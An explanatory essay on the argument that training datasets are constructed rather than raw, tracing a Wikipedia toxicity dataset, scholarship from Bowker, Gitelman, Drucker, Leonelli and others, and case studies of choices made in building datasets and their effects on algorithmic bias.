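# Are training data ever raw? The argument that datasets are constructed, and what it means for algorithmic bias

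## What is a training dataset, and what is meant by bias in one?

A training dataset is a collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns to carry out a task. The model is a mathematical formula that a computer fits to the examples, so programmers do not write out every rule themselves. Lenders, employers, courts and websites use such models to sort people and what people write. Some of the models treat or represent groups of people differently in ways that critics judge wrong, though the critics disagree about what standard to apply. This is usually called algorithmic bias, and a common explanation blames the training data. A number of scholars argue that people always make data rather than find them, and that this changes what it can mean to call a dataset biased.

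### A comment filter, from collection to use

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) described how they built a program to flag abusive comments on English Wikipedia's "talk pages", where editors discuss articles. They started with a corpus, a large body of text, made up of 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015. For a program to learn which comments are attacks, each example needs a label, meaning the answer attached to it. The people who assign labels are called annotators, and Wulczyn and colleagues hired theirs through Crowdflower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

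To choose the question annotators would answer, the researchers tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Annotators had to say whether the comment contained "a personal attack or harassment", with boxes to tick for an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, a quoted attack, some other kind, or none.

Labelling 63 million comments would have cost far too much, so the team also had to decide which ones to label. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, which left roughly 340 examples, very few to train a model on. The team therefore added 78,126 comments that users blocked by Wikipedia for personal attacks had made around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. Attacks made up 11.7% of the combined set, about thirteen times their share of the random sample.

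At least ten annotators judged each comment. To take part, they had to pass a test that the researchers had written, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy on such questions fell below 70%. Even so, the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is in line with other studies of online abuse. The researchers then needed a rule for merging their judgments into one label. They could take the majority vote, or they could keep the fraction, so that a comment which seven of ten annotators called an attack would get the label 0.7.

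The labels that the merging rule produces become the project's "ground truth", which means the project treats them as correct when it trains and tests a model. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) prefer the term "target labels" rather than "ground truth", because these labels are "neither objective nor necessarily representative of reality".

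Wulczyn and colleagues next divided the labelled comments at random into three parts, in the ratio 3:1:1. The largest part was the training data, the second was used to compare versions of the model during development, and the third was kept for testing. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to machine-learning datasets, likens the parts to a student's study guide, practice tests and final exam. A benchmark is a shared dataset on which many teams test their models to compare them. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) uses one such set, about 1.8 million comments that the hosting platform Civil Comments made public after it closed in 2017.

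The Wikipedia team also compared the model with people, again using annotators' judgments as the standard. They split each comment's annotators into two groups, took one group's merged judgment as the truth, and measured how well the other group predicted it. The model did about as well as three annotators pooled.

The last step is use. Since 2017, Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary where Thain and Dixon worked, has offered a free online comment filter called Perspective API. A website sends it a comment and gets back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the *New York Times*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as December 31, 2026.

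### How a model fits labelled examples

One of the models that Wulczyn and colleagues tried is simple enough to write down. It breaks a comment into short runs of characters and gives each run a weight. It then adds up the weights of the runs that occur in the comment and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ record which runs of characters the comment contains, the $w$'s are their weights, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the predicted chance that the comment is an attack. To train the model, the computer compares the prediction $p$ with the label $y$ for each comment, using a penalty called cross-entropy, $-[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$. Suppose seven of ten annotators saw an attack, so that $y = 0.7$. A prediction of 0.2 then gives a penalty of about 1.19, and a prediction of 0.7 gives about 0.61,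 the lowest possible for that comment. The computer repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the total penalty across all the training data. Larger models have far more adjustable numbers, but training them follows the same principle.

The procedure uses only the text and the labels, not the annotators' reasons for choosing those labels. If a word appears mostly in comments labelled as attacks, raising its weight lowers the penalty, whether or not the word is an insult. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) write in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that, unless constrained, such systems often learn "the simplest associations that can predict the labels".

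In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used 127,820 Wikipedia comments that annotators had labelled as toxic or not, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. Since about a tenth of all comments were toxic, this suggests that roughly half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a model that associated the word with toxicity was fitting its training data well.

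Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias in a toxicity model from its intended bias, which is to score toxic comments higher than others. They define unintended bias as better performance on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They treat unfairness separately because it depends on how the model is used. If a model scores comments about gay life too high, a site that deletes high-scoring comments would make gay life hard to discuss, while a site that reviews them first might publish them sooner than the rest.

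### General-purpose language models

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn in stages, and the first stage needs no annotators. Developers assemble a pre-training corpus, a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next in a passage. Training then adjusts the model to make the one that actually came next more likely, so the text itself serves as the label. Afterwards, developers train the model further on human judgments. People write example answers or say which of two answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. They also use automatic graders, for instance to check whether computer code runs.

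Hartmann and colleagues report that developers at Google and DeepMind used Perspective to score candidate training text and removed what it flagged before training their language models. Annotators' judgments about online comments therefore helped determine which text some much larger models were trained on.

### The common picture of bias

Dixon and colleagues blamed an imbalance in the training data, which is the explanation most people would give. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call it "folk wisdom" that an algorithm trained on the decisions of biased people must reflect their bias. *Biased Programmers?* (2020), a field experiment, lists biased training data and the people who write the programs as the two prominent theories of where algorithmic bias comes from.

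On the usual view, a dataset is a sample of facts that already exist in the world. The sample may be skewed because it contains too few people of one kind or too many bad examples of another, and a model fitted to it will reproduce the skew. The remedy, on this view, is to sample better or to rebalance the existing data.

Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, gave the best-known statement of the view that bias comes from data in June 2020, after a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a pixelated image of Barack Obama into a white man. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," LeCun wrote, adding that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on fairness in AI, replied that "you can't just reduce harms to dataset bias". As The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, recounted, LeCun then said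 he had never meant that data was the only cause. He listed a model's features, its architecture, the objective it optimizes and the way people deploy it as other causes, but held that data was the primary one in modern systems. Six months earlier, Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) had described the view that bias is fixable as the field's orthodoxy.

This view of bias has had successes. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the overused identity terms and retrained the filter. A measure of how much false alarm rates varied between the terms fell from 74.1 to 52.9. When they instead added the same number of randomly chosen passages, the measure rose slightly, to 77.7, so the improvement did not come simply from having more data. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

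Borkan and colleagues later tested two versions of Perspective on simple made-up sentences. More than half the time, the early version gave a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group. A version that Jigsaw had built with the rebalancing method ordered such pairs correctly 91% of the time. The gain was smaller on real comments and appeared mainly in short ones, where Jigsaw had added the most data. There was no gain for comments mentioning Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. This fits researcher Sara Hooker's point, cited in *Bias in the Machine?*, that a fix to the data works only if somebody already knows which attributes are causing the harm and has labelled them reliably.

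This success is odd, though, if bias is a failure to sample the world correctly. The 4,620 passages came from Wikipedia's articles, not from comments, and adding them probably made the training data less like real discussion, in which people do use these words to abuse one another. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching case about a comment filter with the same fault, similarly reports that most comments with identity terms were labelled "toxic", and that when the developers checked the labels, they were correct.

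Biased data does not always produce bias in the same direction. Rambachan and Roth consider police searches, where the records show whether a person carried contraband only if an officer chose to search. In an invented example with 100 pedestrians from one group, twenty behave suspiciously, and ten of those carry contraband. Four of the other eighty also carry it. Unprejudiced officers search only the twenty, so their records show a hit rate of 50%. Officers prejudiced against the group search everyone and find fourteen people with contraband, a rate of 14%. If the records leave out how people behaved, a model trained on the prejudiced officers' searches will rate the group as *less* risky than a model trained on the unprejudiced officers' searches. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal" and prove that it holds under stated assumptions, including that officers honestly record what they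 find. The reversal disappears if the developer trains the model to predict whom the police searched, or counts everyone they did not search as innocent. The prejudiced officers' data then makes the group look more risky, in line with the slogan "bias in, bias out". The direction of the bias therefore depends on the label the developer chooses, even when the officers' prejudice is the same.

### Data as something people make

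Three overlapping fields study such decisions. Media studies examines how media work and how they affect the societies that use them. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology in practice. Critical data studies asks who produces data, how, and with what social effects. Scholars in these fields argue that a dataset is never simply a sample of facts that came already labelled, which is what the slogan "raw data is an oxymoron" means.

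Ciston gives the example of an infrared camera pointed at faces, which records heat but not eye colour, so the choice of instrument limits what the data can represent. The comment filter shows why such choices are a problem for the common picture of bias as a skewed sample. A sample can only be skewed relative to some reference. The number of comments on Wikipedia could serve as one because anyone can count them, but the number of *toxic* comments has no value until somebody has worded a question, chosen annotators and fixed a rule for merging their answers. Small differences in wording can change the count. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that its instructions let annotators apply the label if either was true. A larger or more balanced sample of comments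 would not settle which of these two definitions the filter should follow.

The data still record real events, since people wrote the 63 million comments and annotators ticked the boxes. A different question would have produced a figure other than 0.9%, but once the researchers had fixed the question, they could not choose the answer. The labels also reflected more than the individual annotators' views, because one group's judgments predicted another's, imperfectly but far better than guessing would. People constructed the dataset in the sense that its contents depend both on what happened on Wikipedia and on what the researchers decided to ask, keep and count. Geoffrey Bowker, the historian of information whose remark Paullada and colleagues quote, drew the practical conclusion that data "should be cooked with care".

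## Why do some scholars say that data are never raw?

In *Memory Practices in the Sciences* (2005), Bowker examined how scientists have stored their knowledge over the past two hundred years and how their storage methods affect what they record. According to Spinuzzi's (2009) summary, two of the book's chapters deal with biodiversity research, which pools records from many disciplines. Bowker (2000) had already argued that people who merge biodiversity databases build layers of values into the result, starting with the fields they include, and that later users can hardly remove those values.

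When Bowker wrote about cooking data with care, he was advising people who build databases. He wanted them to discuss openly which times, places and materials a database might represent, and to keep its design flexible. In the same passage he wrote, "Raw data is both an oxymoron and a bad idea." *Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012) opens with that passage.

The title of Gitelman's (2013) essay collection, *“Raw Data” Is an Oxymoron*, borrows Bowker's words to say that the phrase "raw data" contradicts itself. Many of the essays are by historians and literary scholars. Bowker explains the cooking metaphor in the afterword. It comes from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who found that South American myths divided the raw, which stood for nature, from the cooked, which stood for society. Calling data raw therefore treats them as part of nature.

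### Data as the starting point of an argument

The collection opens with a history of the word by Daniel Rosenberg, a historian at the University of Oregon. "Data" is the plural of the Latin *datum*, "something given". In early English, it meant something people granted before an argument began. In a geometry problem, the *data* were the quantities given and the *quaesita* were the quantities sought. The earliest English example in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, from 1646, is "a heap of data" in a religious tract. The phrase refers to a list of propositions about prayer and liturgy that the writer takes as true for the sake of argument.

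Rosenberg contrasts "data" with "fact", which comes from the Latin for "done". A supposed fact stops being a fact when someone shows it is false, but "false data is data nonetheless". If a clerk enters the wrong birth year in a register, the entry is false, but anyone who calculates an average age from the register will still use it as data. Official definitions do not always make this distinction. *Research Software vs. Research Data I* quotes a White House document that defines research data as "recorded factual material".

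To find out how the modern sense of "data" arose, Rosenberg searched for the word in a database of about 136,000 eighteenth-century titles. It appeared in 10,545 works, but most of the hits were Latin and some were scanning errors, so Rosenberg sorted them by hand and kept about 2,300. Early in the century, roughly 70% of the English uses came from mathematics and theology. By its end, those two subjects accounted for about 20%, and medicine, finance, natural history and geography had overtaken them. Writers had also begun to use "data" for the results of experiment and collection, whereas earlier writers had mostly meant premises that nobody was supposed to question.

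Rosenberg jokes that by the time he interpreted his own data he "had cooked it quite well". He had decided what counted as English, what counted as an error and which subject each passage belonged to. Those decisions affected his percentages, but as with the Wikipedia comments, he could not use them to choose the result.

### Photographs and sorting bins

In their introduction to the collection, Gitelman and Jackson say they think interpretation begins before any data are collected, because someone first has to decide what is worth recording and what form the record will take. They point out that people talk as though interpretation came last, after data have been collected, entered, stored and processed.

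Gitelman and Jackson argue that data, like photographs, always have a frame. A photographer has to choose where to stand, where to point the camera and when to take the picture. Early observers praised photographers for capturing "higher" truths, but they were also struck by how little the photographer seemed to do. William Henry Fox Talbot, one of photography's inventors, called his book on it *The Pencil of Nature*, as if light itself drew the picture. This suited an ideal that the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call mechanical objectivity, in which the observer holds back and leaves the work to the instrument. The ideal became dominant in the sciences around the middle of the nineteenth century.

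The comparison with photography supports only a limited conclusion. A frame leaves things out, and a photographer can mislead by choosing it badly, but the picture may still show correctly who was in front of the camera.

Gitelman and Jackson also argue that recording data involves classifying it. Items of data have to be separate but alike in kind, or nobody could count or compare them. This applies to measurements too, since a column of temperatures makes sense only if somebody has decided that readings from different hours and instruments belong together. Gitelman and Jackson ask the reader to imagine sorting a huge stack of paperwork into bins. Halfway through, you want different bins, some papers belong in several, and you end up with one marked "miscellaneous". The annotators of the Wikipedia comments had a similar box for attacks of "some other kind". People stop noticing a sorting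 system once it works smoothly, a point that Gitelman and Jackson take from *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's book on classification.

They "must quickly emphasize", they write, that they are not calling objectivity bad or mythical. They want to describe what people have meant by it at different times, and they call their title "a friendly reminder and a prompt" rather than a thesis.

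### Is the claim a truism?

Gitelman and Jackson doubt that anyone could disagree with their title. They call it a truism and compare "raw data" to "jumbo shrimp", another self-contradictory phrase that people use without harm. One could complain that these scholars are defending something everybody already accepts, and there is a little evidence for this. A researcher on a team asking Rice University faculty how they handle data reported in CASTAC (2016), a blog on the anthropology of science and technology, being "pleasantly surprised" at how widespread the idea was in the natural sciences. But this is only one person's impression of people who think about data for a living.

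Others have written as if data could be raw. Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, wrote in 2008 that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves", a claim that boyd and Crawford quote and reject. According to *Caring for data*, a 2020 study of a research laboratory, media outlets and technology companies often treat data as a natural resource that is "out there", like oil or water. The encyclopedia article on data from ISKO, a society that studies how knowledge is organized, starts from the assumption that "a problematic empiricism has dominated so far".

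*Why Nobody Said Big Data Is Truth*, a reply to Crawford on the technology-policy blog Project DISCO, denies that anyone holds the view she attacks. It accepts that no dataset is perfect but resists what follows from that, claiming that "the more you have, the closer to 'truth' you can get".

boyd and Crawford, who were both at Microsoft Research, had given reasons to doubt this. One of their examples is Twitter, which many researchers were then using to study how people feel and behave. Twitter users are not a cross-section of humanity, and accounts are not people, since some people have several and some accounts belong to programs. Twitter had reported that 40% of its active users signed in only to read. Most researchers could get only about 10% or 1% of public messages, without knowing how the company had picked them. If the company had also removed messages containing certain words, then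 a count of what people talk about would be wrong however many millions of messages it covered.

The worry had a practical origin. In Microsoft's *Exploring the Biases of Big Data*, Crawford recalls Twitter messages about floods in Queensland, Australia. City dwellers sent so many that their observations overshadowed the people worst affected, some of whom had no power or telephone connection. Collecting more messages from Twitter would not have corrected this imbalance.

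Most of this fits the common picture of bias as a skewed sample, but boyd and Crawford raise a different kind of problem when they ask what "user", "participation" and "active" mean. A person who reads every day and never posts counts as active under one definition and not under another. A better sample wouldn't settle which definition to use, just as it wouldn't settle what counts as "toxic". They make the same point about data cleaning, in which researchers decide which variables to count and which to ignore, and call it "inherently subjective". That is a bit strong, because researchers can often give good reasons for a cleaning rule and other people can check whether it throws away something that matters, though someone still has to choose the rule.

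### The argument in steps

These authors do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument. Put in steps, what they share comes to roughly this:

1. To make a record, somebody must decide what to record, by what means, and in which categories or units.
2. The things recorded do not settle these decisions. People with other purposes could reasonably have decided differently.
3. Different decisions would have produced different data, and sometimes the difference matters to those who use them.
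4. Data would be raw only if no such decisions had gone into them.
5. Therefore no data are raw.

Rosenberg's hand-sorting shows how even a simple word count involves decisions. Bowker's afterword gives an example in which such decisions matter a great deal. People who measure life by the genome, because they can quantify it, store seeds in seed banks. This saves genetic information but not the communities in which the organisms lived.

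These steps support a modest claim, that every dataset results from choices that people could have made differently and that affect its use. A stronger claim is that data do not report anything that exists independently of the people who made them. This requires a further premise, that the choices *alone* determine what the data contain. The five steps do not support that premise, and ordinary research counts against it. The same collection has a chapter by David Ribes and Steven Jackson on scientists who have sampled stream water around Baltimore for many years. Besides their published figures, the scientists keep old field sheets and a cold room full of water samples, partly so that they can analyse the samples again when better techniques appear. Keeping samples for this purpose makes sense only if they could reveal something that the scientists' original decisions did not determine.

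Most of these scholars hold the modest version. Bowker's advice to cook data with care would be pointless if all cooking were equally good. boyd and Crawford call it an error to equate Twitter users with people in general, which is possible only if there are facts to get wrong. Gitelman and Jackson also hold the modest version, judging by their remarks on objectivity, although they write that we call data up out of an "undifferentiated blur". Taken literally, that would leave nothing for a category to fit or miss.

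Rosenberg writes that "data has no truth" and that the data we collect may have no relation to reality beyond the reality they help us construct. This can sound more radical than it is, because he is making a claim about the word "data." Calling something data means that people are treating it as given, whether or not it is true. His claim does not imply that the entries in a particular table are false or that nobody could check them.

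### "Capta" and "situated data"

Johanna Drucker comes closest to the strong version. In 2011 she proposed that her colleagues in the digital humanities, the field that applies computing to literature, history and art, "reconceive all data as capta". *Capta* is Latin for "taken", and Drucker thought it more accurate because observers actively take their data, whereas the word "data" suggests that they are given. *Why Digital Humanists Should Emphasize Situated Data over Capta* (Lavin, 2021) examines her proposal.

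Drucker, writing about charts, argued that a bar chart looks so simple that it hides the interpretation behind its figures. She opposed realism, by which she meant treating the world as self-evident and observation as mechanical. She wrote that nothing in the world gives rise to a record "except through constructed expressions". Even this is weaker than the strong version, since she also describes data as "constructed as an interpretation of the phenomenal world", and an interpretation needs something to interpret. But she says much more about the observer's part than about how the world could show an interpretation to be mistaken.

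Lavin agrees with Drucker that people make data and that charts can hide this. He objects to Drucker's new word, "capta", and first to the etymology behind it. In Euclid's geometry, a "given" could be the conclusion of an earlier step rather than something supplied by nature. If the lengths of lines A and B are given, and line C equals A minus B, then the length of C is given too. In 1728 Ephraim Chambers's *Cyclopædia* explained that people in philosophy and medicine had borrowed the term for any quantity that "for the Sake of a present Calculation, is taken for granted". People can take a number for granted in a calculation without believing that it came from nature. So the word "data" already allows for the human role that Drucker wanted "capta" to emphasize.

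A Latin root also doesn't determine what an English word means now, as "plastic" and "campus" show. *Capta* can mean "captured" as well, and the Romans stamped *Judæa capta* on coins to celebrate their conquest of Jerusalem. Lavin accepts that this sense may suit companies that secretly sell information about their users, but he thinks it is misleading for data in general. Giving up the word "data" would also make it harder for scholars to talk to scientists, or to say "database".

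Lavin prefers the term "situated data", which draws on the feminist theorist Donna Haraway's idea of situated knowledge. He keeps the ordinary word "data" but attaches an account of who made the data, under what conditions, for what purpose, and what they left out. He regards this information as a vital part of a dataset. He also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Helen Longino. People may call science objective because they think it describes the world as it is, or because scientists accept and reject hypotheses by criteria that are not arbitrary or personal. Someone who doubts that any dataset describes the world as it is can still expect its makers to use such criteria.

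### Does it follow that any dataset is as good as any other?

Critics worry that the view that data are never raw leads to relativism. If people construct all data, it may seem that the only basis for calling one dataset better than another is a preference for the people who made it. boyd and Crawford deny that all interpretations are equal, but denying this doesn't explain what makes some better than others.

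The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli argues that an object counts as data because people use it as evidence in an inquiry, not simply because of what it is made of or how it came about. In *What distinguishes data from models?* (2019), she describes research in which scientists photograph plants and analyse the images by computer. The technicians want good specimens and images free of breakdowns and mistakes. The computer scientists want images that a program can analyse efficiently, the data managers want files that other people can find and reuse, and the biologists want an accurate record of the plant at the time it was photographed. Their criteria only partly overlap, so what counts as data can change from one step to the next.

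On this view, whether something is data depends on its use, but the evidence is not a matter of taste. Suppose a biologist measures leaves from a photograph. The biologist determines whether the photograph is data at all, but the accuracy of the measurement depends on the leaf, the lens and the distance. A blurred picture may be useless for measuring leaves and still be good evidence that the plant had flowered. Once someone has said what a dataset is for, other people can test whether it serves that purpose. A text in philo.at's *Rohdaten ist ein Oxymoron* makes a similar point about species. The concept of species is "highly problematic", yet biologists can describe most organisms in the aggregate as if the categories were real, because the world has enough structure for the categories to have real consequences.

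*Culture, Theory, Data*, a 2022 introduction to an issue of a literary journal, reaches nearly the same view by combining Rosenberg's argument with Gitelman and Jackson's. People construct every number in a table, and the numbers become data when someone provisionally accepts them as given for a particular argument. Because the acceptance is provisional, someone else can withdraw it and ask how the numbers were produced.

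Leonelli's account does not settle which inquiry people ought to pursue. Each of Jigsaw's two definitions of toxicity could produce a sound dataset, with labels that people could test against that definition. Those tests would not show which definition a website should use, and people who disagree about that will have to argue about what the filter is for.

### Staff who make data raw

A last objection is that "raw" has a legitimate everyday meaning, which is data that nobody has yet averaged, corrected or summarized. People often have reason to ask for such data, as campaigners for open government data did from 2007 onwards. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, got an audience to shout for raw data, and in 2013 the G8 governments promised to release their data as far as possible in "original, unmodified form".

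For *Rawification and the careful generation of open government data*, Denis and Goëta (2017) spent two years observing and interviewing staff in French administrations that were trying to meet this demand. These included city halls, groupings of municipalities, a regional government, transport companies and the national open-data team. Their first finding was that most officials had documents, tables and software but did not think of themselves as having data. One project manager had held thirty meetings to find out what existed, and at each one people named five more colleagues to see.

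Then the staff had to get the data out, but most of the software had no export function. A database manager in one town hall counted at least fifty different databases, some with records going back thirty years. Another compared the job to going through people's sock drawers, because everyone has the same drawer but arranges it differently.

The next step was to change the data themselves. In the election files, a column might carry the candidate's name, the party's name or both, depending on the year, so a manager made them uniform. Transport staff had written "Bd GDG" for Boulevard du Général de Gaulle, an abbreviation that everyone in the department understood but passengers would not. Saving a table in the simplest shared format removed the colours and the merged cells that had meant something to its users. Denis and Goëta stress that the original files had worked well for the people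 who kept them. Many of the "errors" in those files became errors only when outsiders were going to read them.

Denis and Goëta conclude that raw data are "not an illusion, but a complex and fragile thing to be manufactured". They take seriously a word that one manager made up. She had received a spreadsheet full of colleagues' comments and charts but wanted only the daily figures, so she said she had to "re-rawify" the data by stripping out the rest.

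The slogan and the everyday usage can therefore both be right. In everyday usage, data are "raw" relative to some later stage of processing. The ten judgments on a Wikipedia comment are rawer than the single label that the researchers made from them, and anyone who wants to know how far the annotators disagreed needs the judgments. But the judgments depend on a question that somebody worded, so they are not raw in the sense that Bowker and Gitelman reject. People who ask for rawer data are asking for data shaped by fewer decisions, which may be well worth having.

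Denis and Goëta also return to the Latin root. The sociologist Bruno Latour suggested that the French should call data *obtenues*, "obtained", instead of *données*, "given". In the offices that Denis and Goëta studied, data were both, because the staff had to obtain them so that the public could take them as given. In one transport agency, the people who drew the network map and those who scheduled the buses used different names for the same stops. The format for public timetables requires consistent stops, so the staff had to make the names uniform. A programmer who downloads the finished file to build a travel app sees one name for each stop and no sign that the two departments had used different ones.

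## What choices do people make when they build a dataset?

Like the programmer with the bus timetable, people who train models on a published dataset usually see a finished file and little of the work behind it. Researchers have studied that work by observing it in laboratories, interviewing dataset makers and reading what the makers published. Makers state a problem, choose sources, sample from them, measure, clean the results, define classes and release the dataset, which other people then reuse. The order is rough, and makers often go back to earlier steps.

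### Stating the problem

Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, reports on a two-year stay in a European laboratory that develops image-processing algorithms. Jaton took part in its seminars and recorded the weekly meetings of two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher who were working on "saliency detection", or finding the parts of a picture that draw the eye. They had to make a new ground truth before they could propose a new algorithm. Jaton calls this work "ground-truthing", and it includes deciding what the problem is, what the algorithm will receive and what it should return.

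The field had taken shape through a decision of this kind. In 1998, researchers who tried the first saliency algorithm on ordinary photographs admitted that they could not evaluate it objectively, since observers might disagree about what stood out. In 2007, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the task to finding the one object that stands out most in a picture. They collected 130,099 pictures online and kept the 20,840 that they judged to contain only one such object. Three people then drew a rectangle around the object in each picture, and the researchers kept the picture if the rectangles had at least 80% of their pixels in common. About 13,000 pictures passed, and nine more people relabelled 5,000 of them.

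Researchers could compare saliency algorithms on photographs for the first time, but only on pictures that people agreed about. A street scene with two equally striking people would have had no right answer. The labellers agreed so well partly because Liu and colleagues had removed the pictures they were most likely to disagree about.

Extending an example of Jaton's shows how much a score depends on the labels. An algorithm finds 30 of 48 labelled targets and also picks out 12 things that nobody labelled. Its recall, the share of targets that it found, is 30/48, or about 0.62. Its precision, the share of its finds that were targets, is 30/42, or 0.71. If the labellers had also marked six of those 12 things as targets, the same output would have a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.86.

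Algorithms are usually seen as the best available solutions to given problems. Jaton does not reject this view, but adds that somebody had to construct the problems. Constructing the problem matters a great deal when people cannot observe what they care about and have to predict a proxy instead, such as arrests as a proxy for crimes. Jaton's evidence comes from one small project in one laboratory, and a conference rejected the project's paper, so we cannot tell from it how typical the project was.

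### Choosing sources and drawing a sample

Engdahl (2025), in *Pixels and Weights*, followed the makers of a benchmark for 14 months, mainly online. Engdahl conducted 15 interviews, watched recorded workshops, and read the project's forum and its instructions to annotators. The benchmark consists of videos of everyday activities, filmed by nearly a thousand people in many countries with head-mounted cameras.

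The makers began with a list of everyday activities from an American government survey of domestic life. The list did not always fit volunteers in other countries, so a senior member of the team, whom Engdahl calls Jane, asked them about their normal routines and suggested that they film the listed activities they usually did. When someone mentioned rock climbing, which was not listed, Jane asked for that too, but she did not want many hours of cycling. The staff also told volunteers to keep tattoos out of the picture where possible. People who answer such surveys tend to leave out morally sensitive activities, and the finished dataset places daily life "primarily in the kitchen, not the toilet".

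The makers described the footage as "unscripted" and captured "in the wild". Engdahl disputes this because the team had agreed the activities beforehand, shown volunteers a sample recording and taught them how to keep their hands in view. One volunteer spoke of "performance anxiety". Engdahl also denies that the footage shows natural behaviour captured from a detached point of view, and the makers were certainly not detached. Still, people who filmed themselves cooking really did cook, often in their own kitchens, and "unscripted" may fairly distinguish this from actors following a script in a studio. Engdahl did not test whether models trained on the footage do worse with people who have not been briefed.

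Money can also affect who ends up in a sample. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 dataset makers by video call between July and September 2022. Crawford had earlier questioned Twitter data with boyd. Orr and Crawford started with the makers of the most cited datasets and found other interviewees through contacts. Most interviewees worked at universities or nonprofits because company employees were reluctant to talk, and the researchers do not claim that the group is representative.

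One interviewee, who helped make the IKEA Assembly dataset, had wanted a balance of men and women. But the team was short of time and money and did not want to discard recordings, so it kept them all. Men are overrepresented as a result, and the imbalance reflects the project's budget rather than who assembles furniture.

Other dataset makers tried to avoid selecting data by collecting as much as they could, and some expected the volume to outweigh poor or harmful material. But the bigger a dataset is, the less its makers know about it. "At some point, the dataset becomes too large to audit," said one of the people who worked on C4, a large corpus of web text.

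### Measuring and cleaning

*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a position paper from a leading machine-learning conference, collects cases in which such choices had later effects. The first is MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues made in the 1990s. Because computers were weak, they shrank each image from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28, which reduced the number of pixels by about 95%. Researchers have since trained thousands of classifiers that accept only images of the smaller size, and anyone who wants to use one on a modern scan has to shrink the scan first. The choice limits what the classifiers can be used for, though the paper gives no evidence that it caused them to misclassify digits.

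In their more worrying medical example, some openly available collections of MRI scans had gone through processing steps that nobody documented. Shimron and colleagues, cited by Högberg and colleagues, reported that these steps made the task artificially easy and that a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans. A hospital that saw only the benchmark score would not have known to expect this drop.

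Cleaning can also change whose words a dataset contains. To remove pornography, the makers of C4 dropped pages that contained words from a public list of obscenities. They used the list unedited. One of them told Orr and Crawford that editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the dataset. But the list already reflected other people's beliefs, which the team adopted without examining them. The filter removed a disproportionate amount of health information for LGBTQI+ people and of text in marginalised English dialects. The same interviewee later called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" for its purpose.

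### Defining classes

Högberg and colleagues also describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain. The model was right 74% of the time. The team then relabeled the same pixels using only five broader types and trained a new model, which was right 92% of the time.

The second model is not necessarily better at recognising terrain. Suppose the team had kept the first model and merged the classes in its answers. Every right answer would have stayed right, and some wrong ones would have become right because two types that the model confused now had the same name. Merging classes can only raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. It also makes a random guess more likely to be right. With equally common classes, a random guess is right about 7% of the time among 14 classes and 20% of the time among five.

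Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can judge which set of labels is right without knowing how the labels will be used. People choosing a rover's landing site would have to decide which distinctions they need and how many mistakes they can accept.

Merging classes can also destroy information. In a widely used mushroom dataset, the makers took their labels from a field guide and counted species of unknown edibility as poisonous. This is sensible for someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom, but the dataset does not record which species were unknown, so later researchers cannot use it to train a model to label a mushroom's edibility as unknown.

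### Releasing and reusing

A dataset's first users may work for the company it describes. Julian McAuley, who made a dataset of Amazon product reviews, told Orr and Crawford that people at Amazon ask him about it. He thought they probably used it while they waited for permission to use the company's own data. People who reuse data also tend not to check it. A maker of TweetEval, a benchmark built from existing collections of Twitter messages, said the team had not looked for biases because most of those collections "were already published". Many interviewees left responsibility for a dataset's effects to their lawyers or to its users. Engdahl (2024), summarizing the study of everyday activities, points out that a benchmark also spreads its limitations because researchers measure new models against it.

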